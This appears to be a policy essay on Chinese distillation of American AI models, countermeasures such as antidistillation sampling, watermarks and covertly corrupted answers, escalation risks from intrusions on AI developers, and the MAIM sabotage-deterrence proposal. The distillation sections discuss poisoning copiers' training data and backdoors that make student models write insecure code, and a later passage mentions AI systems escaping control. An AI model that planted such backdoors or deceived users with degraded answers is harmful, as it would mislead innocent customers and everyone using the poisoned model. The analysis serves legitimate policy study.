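The agencies recommend stronger identity checks, closer monitoring of heavy users and sharing information between companies. They also suggest changing the answers that copiers receive, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* describes different measures for suspected and confirmed cases. A developer could give a suspect less reasoning, vary the style of its answers or present correct information in different ways. It could also switch the suspect to a less capable model without telling them. Once it has confirmed malicious distillation, it could alter the responses, also without telling the customer.

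The Next Web says the advice covers subtle alterations for suspects as well as confirmed cases, and complains that the government is telling companies to degrade service for people they have proved nothing against. That is a fair description of secretly switching suspects to a weaker model, even if the agencies reserve other alterations for confirmed cases. Developers should also tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour, or the researchers would publish tests of a model that ordinary customers do not get.

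The safeguards that Anthropic described in September are milder, and none involves giving false answers. The company bans accounts, requires proof of identity, summarises Claude's reasoning and restricts how new customers can edit earlier parts of a conversation. These measures seem to have had some effect, but they can also divert copying to other developers. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's best model, because its staff thought the safeguards there were weaker.

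### Watermarks and answers that teach badly

Researchers have also tried to make answers less useful to copiers while keeping them useful to readers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes one method. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word. The method uses a small model as a stand-in for the copier's to estimate which choices would teach it least, then makes those choices more likely. In experiments, models trained on the resulting reasoning did considerably worse at mathematics. The method also makes the original model somewhat less accurate, and stronger protection reduces accuracy further. The experiments used small models, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for a company that serves a frontier model to millions of people.

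A watermark doesn't harm the copier's model, but it makes the copying easier to prove. In a common version, the developer secretly makes its model favour words from a list that changes with the preceding text. If half of all words are on the list at any point, ordinary text will use listed words about 50 per cent of the time, and watermarked text perhaps 60 per cent. When a share g of n words comes from the list, the result is z = 2(g − 0.5)√n standard deviations above what chance would produce. For 1,000 words at 60 per cent, z is 6.3, which would almost never happen by luck.

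A student trained partly on watermarked answers would show a fainter preference for the listed words. If it used them 51 per cent of the time, the developer would need 62,500 words to reach a z of 5, a result that would occur by chance about three times in ten million. The developer could easily collect that many words from a model that anyone can download, as many Chinese models are. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected such training in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* even when only 5 per cent of the student's training text was watermarked.

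Watermarks would help with the dispute over Kimi K3, but they would not settle it. The student model might have learned from Claude answers that other people had posted online, and a copier could weaken the watermark by rewriting the answers. Zhipu's cleaning method used Claude, so it would presumably have restored the watermark. A watermark also cannot show how much the copier gained.

### Whether spoiling the answers is sabotage

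Refusing to answer a copier is not sabotage, because it does not damage or alter the copier's model. The model ends up worse than it would have been with more answers, but no worse than before, and its owner had no right to those answers. The same seems true of showing only a summary of the reasoning, and of secretly switching the copier to a weaker model that answers as well as it can, though a paying customer could fairly call the switch dishonest.

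A developer that deliberately gives false answers to make the student model worse is poisoning its training data, even though the copier collects that data itself. The developer could reply that it didn't access anyone's computer and that the copier can avoid all harm by no longer copying. These are good arguments that the act might be justified, but it is still data poisoning.

Corrupted answers that only waste the copier's training budget do limited harm. A backdoor that makes the student model write insecure code is much worse, because it would affect everyone who later used the model, probably including some Americans.

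| Response | Effect on the copier's model | Effect on an honest customer flagged by mistake | Sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or ban | Stops learning from this teacher | Loses the service, but knows and can complain | No |
| Watermark | None | Very little | No |
| Summarise the reasoning | Learns less | Sees less of how the model reached its answer | No |
| Secretly serve a weaker model | Learns less | Pays for a better model than they get | Probably not |
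| Secretly corrupt answers | Learns errors or hidden behaviour | May act on false information | Yes, if the aim is to damage the model |

The law gives little guidance. The ban on hacking back does not obviously apply, since the developer would only be answering a request. No court seems to have decided whether giving a false answer to a request made under a false name can count as intentional damage under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a frontier developer corrupting answers to damage a copier's model.

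If a developer did spoil its answers, the copier might find it hard to tell. A disappointing student model could result from spoiled answers, a secretly weaker teacher model or an ordinary training mistake. The copier could run the code it received or check the mathematics, and discard whatever was wrong. This would catch crude corruption fairly well, so a developer that wanted to do lasting damage would have to use subtler errors, which honest customers are also least likely to notice. A Chinese company that discovered deliberate corruption could also point out that three American security agencies had recommended secretly altering answers. The developer might see the corruption as a way to protect its product, but Beijing could reasonably suspect that it was American government policy.

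### Who else would read the spoiled answers

Honest customers can look like copiers. Anthropic's February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, and a programmer whose coding assistant sends requests automatically could produce that many quickly. Suppose a developer has a million accounts and 5,000 of them belong to copiers. A detector that catches 95 per cent of copiers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else would flag 4,750 copiers and 4,975 honest customers.

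If the developer bans every customer it suspects of copying its model, the honest ones will complain and it can correct many of its mistakes. If it secretly gives them worse answers, few will know to complain, and the developer loses its best way of finding out how often it is wrong. This is a strong argument for refusing service, even if worse answers would hurt the copiers more.

Even if a company could identify every copier, the answers it corrupted could still reach other people. Resellers mix distillation with requests from unrelated customers, and some requests arrive through access keys stolen from legitimate companies. Forwarded requests are even more worrying. Moonshot allegedly sent other people's questions to Claude, including those of an engineer building an internal system for a major Chinese state-owned company. If Anthropic had been corrupting the answers it sent Moonshot,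 faulty code could have gone into that system, even though the engineer had copied nothing and did not know that Claude was involved. China might well have seen this as an American attack on a state company.

### From a company's complaint to a government's

OpenAI and Anthropic both made their accusations in February 2026, OpenAI in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. The White House endorsed the complaint in April, when the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). According to TechRadar, the State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter abroad.

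In July, American trade officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu. The regulators defended the practice and said they were open to acting against actual theft of intellectual property, but made no commitments. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly threatened sanctions and the use of the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. China first warned of countermeasures four days later.

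So far the threats have gone further than the actions. By mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's armed forces. The main new measure, in force since 19 November, requires licences for some foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. It may hurt the accused companies more than any safeguard, but it restricts access to chips, so it is not simply a punishment for distillation. There seems to be no public report of a Chinese countermeasure aimed specifically at the distillation accusations.

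Just Security proposes increasing the pressure in stages, each with clear conditions for lifting it. The government would first put the companies on the Entity List, then sanction the individuals and resellers involved, and block the companies' American assets and dealings only if they kept copying. According to the article, Chinese retaliation is a serious risk, but American AI developers do little business in China, so Beijing would probably gain more from restricting exports of critical minerals. The harm from a dispute that the AI companies started could therefore fall on manufacturers that need those minerals, which gives the AI companies less reason to be cautious.

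### Why a company might exaggerate or keep quiet

Anthropic has several reasons to publicise distillation. A warning helps other developers recognise the same accounts and may embarrass the copiers into stopping. It also supports the company's long-standing case for restricting chip exports. In February Anthropic argued that the Chinese progress that seemed to show the restrictions were failing depended in significant part on copying, and that copying on this scale also requires advanced chips. Both claims may be true, but Anthropic benefits if people believe them. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may worry less about cheap Chinese models if those models seem to depend on Claude.

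Given these incentives, Anthropic's claims about benefit deserve more scepticism than its counts. Inventing 151 million exchanges would be risky, because former employees or the agencies could expose it. It would be much easier to choose the most impressive measure, or to imply that a large number of exchanges means a large benefit.

Other developers may have good reasons to disclose less. Customers learn from a disclosure that thousands of fake accounts got through, and copiers learn which ones the company noticed. A disclosure can also reveal how closely the company looks at what people type. Anthropic could describe the Chengdu footage only because it had examined the request, and a customer who enters confidential information might find that more alarming than the copying.

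## The argument that ambiguity leads to escalation, premise by premise

Governments have so far treated distillation as copying, and nobody has to wonder whether it is really sabotage. An intrusion into a developer's network is different. Some scholars fear that intrusions of this kind could lead to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe because one side took a step it did not expect the other to find so threatening. Applied to AI, the argument has five premises:

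1. Rival states intrude on AI developers in peacetime.
2. An intruder can turn access gained for spying to damage.
3. The victim cannot tell which the intruder intends.
4. An uncertain victim assumes the worst.
5. The victim's response provokes a stronger one.

A theft leads to a crisis in this way only if all five premises hold. The first three are fairly safe, though the first rests more on inference than one might expect. The last two are doubtful.

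### Where the argument comes from

In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour can't be sure of the reason and arms too, and both end up less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and preparations for the two look alike.

Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* applies the security dilemma to hacking. States break into rivals' networks for defence as well as attack, and a state that discovers an intrusion has trouble telling which it is. Two governments that wanted only security could therefore break into each other's systems and each become convinced that the other was preparing an attack.

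Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, describes three ways a state could wrongly conclude that someone was attacking its nuclear forces. It could mistake espionage for an attack, malware could spread by accident from ordinary military networks to nuclear ones, or the state could blame its main opponent for something a third party did. He restricts his argument to nuclear forces and their command systems, where a mistake could be catastrophic, and AI developers are not in that position today.

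Hoffman comes closest to applying the argument to AI, though his subject is machine-learning systems that defend networks. He adapts two routes to escalation from Jervis and Jason Healey. In peacetime, each intrusion makes the victim feel less secure and so more inclined to intrude in return, until one operation goes far enough to cause a crisis. Once a crisis has begun, states feel pressure to strike first because cyberattacks work best with surprise. Hoffman adds that an attack designed around a rival's machine-learning defences may stop working when the rival retrains them, which tempts its owner to use it before then.

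Evidence that governments usually respond mildly to hacking counts heavily against the peacetime route to escalation, which needs many responses, each a little stronger than the last. It counts less against the crisis route, because that route needs only one bad decision.

### Rivals intrude on AI developers in peacetime

In September 2026, Google's threat researchers reported that spies and extortion gangs had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models between April and June. The targets included AI companies and organisations that use AI in government, the armed forces and healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Google's example of state espionage was a Chinese group it calls UNC6508. Reuters' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026) reports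 that the group targeted academic, medical and military research institutions between September 2023 and November 2025. It sought information on AI as well as military strategy, unmanned vehicles, cyber warfare and medicine.

The clearest cases of model theft that Google reported were crimes for money. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one in which attackers took drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish them unless it paid. In another, attackers took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that makes AI media tools and tried to extort it.

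*Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), by the security company Proofpoint, describes a different kind of espionage, in which TA419, a group aligned with China, impersonated well-known experts in July 2026 to steal passwords. The hackers posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and invited people to join an invented advisory committee on AI policy. Anyone who replied got a link to a fake Microsoft login page that captured the whole session, including the one-time code. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) reports that in February the group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee asking for comments on the military use of Claude.

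The hackers in a recent campaign apparently wanted to know what American officials were going to do about AI. Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* reports that the campaign targeted fewer than ten people, and that Proofpoint saw in it an interest in policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". China has long denied carrying out cyber espionage. A later Infosecurity Magazine overview describes the campaign as an effort to gain insights on AI development, which makes it sound closer to industrial espionage than it was.

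Neither set of findings includes a named case of a state breaking into a frontier developer's network. In February 2026 Google said it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled and usually state-backed hackers. Its September findings imply that AI labs were among the targets, but the published summaries do not name any. Two other incidents come close. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* mentions an earlier phishing campaign by another China-linked group whose targets included OpenAI employees. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details about the company's technology, but OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual.

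The premise is probably still true. An intelligence service that searches medical laboratories for AI research would be unlikely to leave the leading AI companies alone, and the experts who spoke to RAND thought that most top-tier state attacks never become public. But this is an inference about how spies behave, and neither TA419 nor UNC6508 proves it.

### Access for spying can be turned to damage

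Two Russian operations show how similar the access can be. According to the American and British governments, Russian military intelligence hid a destructive program called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software in 2017. It spread around the world and caused billions of dollars of damage. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid a program in updates to Orion, a network-management product made by the American company SolarWinds, and used it to spy. In both cases the attackers could run their own code on the machines of anyone who installed the update, so they could choose whether to spy or do damage.

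Spies also find new uses for access they already have. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a group known for espionage, of running AI models inside cloud systems it had broken into, at the victims' expense. This is theft of computing power, not sabotage, but it is an example of a spy group using its access for something other than espionage.

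Erica and Shawn Lonergan, two American scholars of cyber conflict, make the best objection to this premise. In their 2023 book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, they argue that cyber operations are poor tools of escalation, partly because a useful attack requires extensive preparation for a particular target and its effects are hard to predict. Similarly, a spy who has copied a model can't necessarily plant a backdoor that survives the rest of training.

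This is right about subtle sabotage such as fast16, but an intruder with write access can delete checkpoints without knowing anything about machine learning. Backups would limit the harm, but a delay of two or three weeks might be all a state wanted during a crisis, and it wouldn't matter much if the victim noticed. The premise therefore holds better for crude damage than for the hidden kind that makes AI unusual.

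### Victims cannot tell which is intended

Acton gives several reasons why discovering a spy in a sensitive network is so alarming. Working out what a piece of malware can do takes time, and in a crisis leaders may have to decide before the analysts finish. Even if the analysts establish that the malware can only spy, the intruder might use the same weakness to bring in something destructive until the defenders find and fix that weakness. A state that finds a spy in its command network also knows that some of its defences failed, whereas it usually doesn't know whether its camouflage worked when a satellite photographs its missiles.

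Victims can often judge an intruder's purpose if they have time. A little over three weeks after the SolarWinds operation came to light, American agencies publicly described it as intelligence gathering. They made that judgment before they had repaired everything and without needing to be certain, though it could have been wrong.

A more accurate premise is that victims cannot *quickly* tell espionage from sabotage. This strengthens the argument for crises but weakens it for peacetime, when a government can wait for its investigators. More time may not settle the question for a frontier model, because no search can yet rule out a well-made backdoor. After a month, the owner might know exactly which files the intruder opened and still not know whether the model is safe to use.

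### Uncertain victims assume the worst

This premise has some historical support. American officials talked of war over Moonlight Maze and suspected Iraq in Solar Sunrise, and both times they were too pessimistic. Acton expects this pessimism to be stronger in a crisis. If a nuclear command system fails because its parts are old, its operators may prefer to believe it was a cyberattack, because otherwise they would be responsible. A government that thinks its opponent can attack without leaving signs might even decide that it is under attack when there are no signs of it.

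Acton's point applies fairly well to AI. Training runs often fail, and engineers who have just lost a month of work on a military model would have the same reason to suspect sabotage.

But someone who assumes the worst when deciding what to repair may not do so when deciding whether to retaliate. A company may sensibly retrain a model when it puts the chance of tampering at 6.5 per cent, because retraining costs money but harms nobody else. A president who ordered an attack on a Chinese data centre at the same odds would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. Escalation requires leaders to assume the worst in the second kind of decision, and evidence from the first kind doesn't show that they do. The United States did not use force in response to Moonlight Maze or Solar Sunrise, however alarmed its officials were.

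Experiments also give the premise little support. In a 2019 study, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans hypothetical attacks on the United States that differed in method (cyber, conventional or nuclear) but could have the same effects. Respondents were considerably less willing to escalate after a cyberattack, even when it did as much harm as the other attacks. This suggests that leaders would face less public pressure to retaliate than one might fear. But the respondents were members of the public, and they knew they were reading about an attack, so the study did not test how people would respond to an intruder whose purpose was unclear.

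A war game that Schneider ran with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, published in 2023, comes closer to Acton's scenario. Its 580 players worked in teams, each leading a fictional nuclear-armed state through a crisis. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the opponent's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system might be vulnerable to one. Fear of their own vulnerability gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. The researchers worried more about the teams with the cyber weapon, because confidence in it encouraged them to plan more aggressive attacks on the opponent's nuclear forces.

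Players in a game know that nobody will die, so they may be bolder or less frightened than real leaders. If the result does carry over to real crises, the usual argument may be about the wrong side. A government that believes it can disable its rival's most important model at will might be more dangerous than one that has just found an intruder in its network.

### Responses provoke stronger responses

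Hoffman concedes that cyber operations have rarely provoked forceful responses. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted cyber incidents from 2001 to 2011. Of 126 pairs of states with an active rivalry, only 20 had fought in cyberspace, and these pairs accounted for 110 incidents, most of them minor.

None of the 110 incidents seems to have provoked an armed response, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the risk is negligible. If each incident carried a 2.7 per cent chance of an armed response, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 110. At that rate, twenty more incidents would have a 42 per cent chance of producing at least one. The real rate is probably much lower, but the calculation shows that a decade of peaceful outcomes is weak evidence about rare events. The evidence is weaker still because most of the incidents were minor.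 The count also covers only incidents that became public, and it ended long before anyone thought of AI models as strategic assets.

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, offered one of several explanations for the restraint when he argued in 2019 that cyber conflict is mostly an intelligence contest. States have always spied on each other and expect others to do the same, so finding a spy is annoying but not a reason for war. Rovner's contest also covers sabotage, since he includes efforts to disable an opponent's capabilities and the placing of assets for use in a later conflict. If he's right, governments could tolerate even some damage to AI systems as long as both sides treated it as the kind of thing intelligence services do.

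The Lonergans go further and argue that cyber operations can help calm a crisis. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes and reportedly approved a cyberattack on Iranian military systems instead. Responding secretly, or at least without killing anyone, let both governments avoid the pressure that would have followed a bombing. Acton cites another dispute that cooled. In 2018, American counterintelligence officials found that the volume of Chinese activity was lower than before the 2015 understanding on commercial hacking. The improvement may not have lasted, but the confrontation had led to an agreement without provoking stronger attacks.

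The best evidence for the premise also comes from the relationship between Iran and the United States. In the years after Stuxnet, Iranian hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, and American officials blamed Iran for wiping about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Iran had other grievances too, including sanctions, so it's hard to say how much of this was retaliation for Stuxnet. Any retaliation was a response to sabotage that had already happened, not an overreaction to finding a spy.

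Hoffman reports that Healey and Jervis answer this record by arguing that cyber competition has steadily intensified over three decades and that whatever has kept it within limits may not last. The distillation dispute looks like a small example of such intensification. It grew from companies' complaints into threats of sanctions within months, and when the White House joined in, Axios thought the accusation might complicate President Trump's planned visit to Beijing. But there was no ambiguity about whether the Chinese companies were copying Claude or destroying it. Disputes over AI can intensify for ordinary commercial and political reasons, so escalation alone won't confirm the theory that ambiguity causes it.

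### SolarWinds as a test

The SolarWinds operation closely fits the first three premises, except that the victims were not AI developers. The altered updates reached about 18,000 organisations. The SVR then chose far fewer to spy on, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. It was inside some of them for months before the security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the operation in December 2020.

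American politicians reacted strongly to the SolarWinds hack, with Senator Dick Durbin calling it virtually a declaration of war. When the White House formally blamed the SVR in April 2021, it said that the same access had given Russia the ability to spy on or potentially disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems.

The White House nevertheless did not assume the worst when it chose its response. It expelled ten Russian diplomats, imposed sanctions on six Russian technology companies and restricted dealings in Russian government debt. These measures were also a response to other conduct, such as interference in the 2020 election. President Biden said he could have gone further but did not want to "kick off a cycle of escalation and conflict". Russia, which denied responsibility, expelled ten American diplomats in return, and the two presidents met in Geneva that June.

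The United States may have done more in secret. Biden's national security adviser had promised a response that would include "unseen" tools, and nobody outside the government knows what they were. But if the United States did retaliate secretly, Russia does not seem to have responded dramatically. This episode is the best evidence against the argument, because the government knew that the spies could have become saboteurs and still treated them as spies. The same seems broadly true of Volt Typhoon. American agencies believed the hackers were preparing for sabotage, but responded mainly by issuing warnings and removing the intruders.

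SolarWinds is a less reliable guide to an attack on a frontier developer. The SVR targeted government agencies and technology companies that any foreign intelligence service would want to spy on, so espionage was the obvious explanation. American officials also knew that their own agencies did similar things abroad. The White House was under no pressure to act quickly either. It took four months to respond, and Russia's advantage from the theft did not grow enormously in that time.

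### What AI could change

A government that believed a rival was close to a decisive lead in AI might not be willing to wait four months. Anthropic's forecasts give that belief some support, though companies have reasons to think highly of their own products. There is much less evidence that any government has treated a rival's training run as an emergency. The United States restricts chip exports and China complains, which is how states normally compete over valuable technology.

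Decision times are a more complicated case. There is good evidence that attacks are getting faster. Mitchell describes a break-in to a company's cloud systems, investigated by Google, in which the attackers used AI to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. The break-in at Hugging Face was similarly quick. But a fast theft doesn't require a fast response, because the thief already has the files. Speed becomes dangerous if the victim expects damage to follow immediately, or if a government lets software retaliate without human approval. In Schneider's war game, teams that knew they were vulnerable showed some tendency to delegate authority in advance or to automate. This is limited evidence of a danger that governments could avoid.

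Hidden damage has the best technical evidence of the three, since researchers have repeatedly planted backdoors that ordinary tests miss. It could make escalation more or less likely. A state that doesn't know someone has sabotaged its model has nothing to retaliate for, which may be why fast16 caused no public crisis. The greater danger is that a government that can't rule out hidden damage may blame a rival for a training run that failed by itself. It could easily suspect a rival that had publicly threatened such sabotage, as states would under the proposal known as MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction). There seems to be no public case of a government making this mistake about an AI model.

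### The same intrusion during a Taiwan crisis

Suppose an American developer finds a three-month-old hidden administrator account in the system that stores its checkpoints. Someone has used it to copy the weights of a model that the US Navy uses to plan supply routes in the Pacific. Investigators are fairly sure that the intruder was working for China, but they need three weeks to check whether anyone altered the model. In one version of this example, nothing else is happening. In the other, China began to blockade Taiwan last week, and the president has three days to decide whether to send a convoy.

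| | Calm period | Taiwan crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the network | An old account and copied weights | The same |
| Most natural explanation | Theft | Theft, or preparation to disable the model when the convoy sails |
| Time to investigate | Three weeks, or longer if needed | Three days |
| Cost of trusting an altered model | Wasted fuel and some embarrassment | Possibly ships and lives |
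| Cost of switching it off | Some inconvenience | Slower planning, which may be what China wants |
| Likely response to China | Indictments or sanctions | Perhaps a private warning, perhaps an attack on the servers the intruder used |

Hoffman cites a scenario by Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, much like the second column, in which a state discovers during a crisis an intrusion that began months earlier and takes it for an imminent attack. The age of the account is some evidence that China did not create it for this blockade, but that offers little reassurance because China could use it now whatever the original reason. Officials would also be quicker to blame China. Acton expects a state under time pressure to blame whichever opponent it is already facing, and few people in Washington that week would want to hear that the intruder might be a Russian service or another company's runaway agents.

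The president still has choices that don't affect China. The navy could go back to an older version of the model or have officers plan the routes by hand, and the developer could close the account that afternoon. These precautions would address most of the worry about sabotage, though they would slow planning somewhat. If they are available, the crisis makes retaliation more tempting but not necessary. A navy that had forgotten how to plan without the model would be in a much worse position.

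The attack on the intruder's servers is the step most likely to cause serious escalation. An American official might regard it as a limited way to protect the convoy. But China's armed forces might use the same servers, or networks connected to them, in which case they would see the United States disabling Chinese systems on the eve of a naval confrontation. If malware spread from there into anything connected with nuclear weapons, China would be at risk of making one of the mistakes Acton describes. The Lonergans would point out that the United States could attack quickly only if it already had access to the servers, and in many cases it wouldn't. But this limits retaliation only by states that haven't prepared for it, and the cybersecurity dilemma gives both states a reason to prepare.

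China's leaders might also be honestly puzzled by an American warning. An intelligence officer could have opened the account three months earlier as part of routine spying, without telling anyone involved in the blockade. If Washington demanded to know its purpose, Beijing would probably deny that the account existed, as it would if it were planning sabotage.

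## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In the Taiwan example, neither government had announced that it would sabotage the other's AI. Some strategists think that great powers should make this threat openly and in advance. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper was published. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM partly as a prediction of what governments will do anyway, and partly as advice on how to do it less dangerously.

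### Why a rival's lead looks like a threat

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country would most plausibly reach it through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation designs a better one. A country that began this process a few months early might finish it far ahead, with weapons its rivals could not match and perhaps a way to disable their nuclear forces.

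Rivals would have reason to fear such a project. A leading country that kept control of its superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and nobody could hold it to a promise not to. If it lost control, the system might endanger every country. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals would disable the project before it succeeded, and that a country expecting this would not try to race ahead alone.

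MAIM's name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, however, a state attacks before its rival has done anything violent. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace lasted because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM relies on both being ready to do so.

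Whether a country sees reason to sabotage a rival's AI depends largely on how suddenly AI improves. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and that a country which stays close behind has little reason to fear for its survival. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a lead of months into an enormous gap. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with many of its benefits taking years to reach factories and armies. If he is right, an attack may never seem necessary.

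### From spying to open attack

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe steps. The first two columns of the table below summarise it, and the third adds what the victim would probably notice.

| Step | What the attacker does | What the victim would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Quietly learns about the rival's projects | Nothing, or an intruder of unknown purpose |
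| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to make a training run produce a poor model | A disappointing model |
| Open cyberattack | Disrupts a data centre's cooling or power supply | A serious failure, probably recognisable as an attack |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres | An unmistakable attack |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens targets unrelated to AI | A conflict between states |

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Their diagram of the ladder places the theft of model weights above the threshold for covert sabotage, although it leaves the owner's model intact. A reader defending MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article says that stealing weights is "arguably" an attack on an AI project because it narrows the gap between the two countries. This makes sense if only the gap matters, but a government that adopted the same view would have to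 treat a very common aim of spying as a hostile act.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also sets conditions for keeping the arrangement stable. Governments should discuss the escalation ladder with one another, so that each knows the other is prepared to sabotage and nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They should improve their cyberattacks so that they do not have to use missiles, and build data centres away from cities. They should also learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, eventually with the help of inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state should avoid protecting its AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They say a minimal version of the arrangement needs no new treaty, but a more stable one needs verification and enforcement.

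### Why the threat depends on spying

A government can't threaten a project that it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want to deter fully autonomous AI research. Satellites can find a large data centre, but it looks much the same from above whether the models inside are doing AI research or answering customers' questions. To find out, a foreign government would need research plans, internal messages or records of what the chips are doing. Inspections might supply these one day, but until then the government would have to send spies, who would need much the same access as a thief or a saboteur.

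Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rival AI projects, and military hackers little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres. This is a good reason to expect spying, but a much weaker reason to expect the victim to accept it calmly, because the victim will know that the same rival is also preparing attacks.

Rivals' need to observe each other's AI work also conflicts with good security. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might not want companies to reach the highest of RAND's security levels, because rivals could then see less and would have to use more violent means. But a company can't leave a gap that admits only observers, so leaving one would put its own secrets at risk to protect the balance of power.

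In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold makes the related objection that there is "a fine line" between watching a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to get ahead. Suppose Chinese spies enter an American company to check whether it has begun a recursion. They are reassured to find that it hasn't, but they also bring home a training method that saves their own developers six months. The Americans now have more reason to spy on China, and their spies will also be tempted to steal.

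Theft could also make sabotage less likely. Wildeford and Delaney argue that if its own developers fell behind, China might stay competitive by stealing models and so have less need to attack. Delaney adds that China's shortage of chips might keep it behind even if it had the same model. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with weak AI companies, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Better security against theft could therefore give a rival state more reason to sabotage a developer, though model weights are still worth guarding because the thief might be a criminal gang.

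### False alarms and missed advances

Even successful spies might misjudge a rival's progress. The AI Frontiers article points out that new algorithms may matter as much as chips and data centres but are harder to count. DeepSeek spent far less on R1, released in January 2025, than American developers spent on comparable models, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. A government that relied on counting chips could miss the next such advance.

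A state could also see a threat that isn't there. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and Washington concludes that it is racing towards superintelligence. Each side has a reason to understate its progress to avoid sabotage, so a rival may not believe reassuring evidence even when it is accurate. At least a dozen American companies are developing frontier models, and spies would have to watch all of them.

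A government that feared domination by a rival would probably risk attacking on a false alarm. Suppose it thought domination was 20 times as bad as the conflict an attack would cause, and that the attack was sure to work. It would then do better to attack whenever the rival's chance of a breakthrough was above 5 per cent. At odds that low, 19 out of 20 attacks would hit a harmless project. The rival could make the same calculation and decide to attack first.

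Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden advances raise the risk of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that agreed steps and regular talks would make mistakes less likely. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps similarly blames ambiguity more than AI itself, arguing that the danger comes largely from the long uncertain period before the technology arrives.

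This reply is fair as far as the talks are concerned. But under MAIM, governments are also supposed to get better at sabotage, and a government with an attack ready can act on a false alarm much faster than one that has to prepare. In Schneider's war game, players who had a cyber weapon made more aggressive plans, which is some reason to take this risk seriously.

### Whether a rival would believe the threat, or care

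Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published an early critique of MAIM for RAND, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Mazarr later restated their main points, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that a country that reached superintelligence first might be able to block an attack. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

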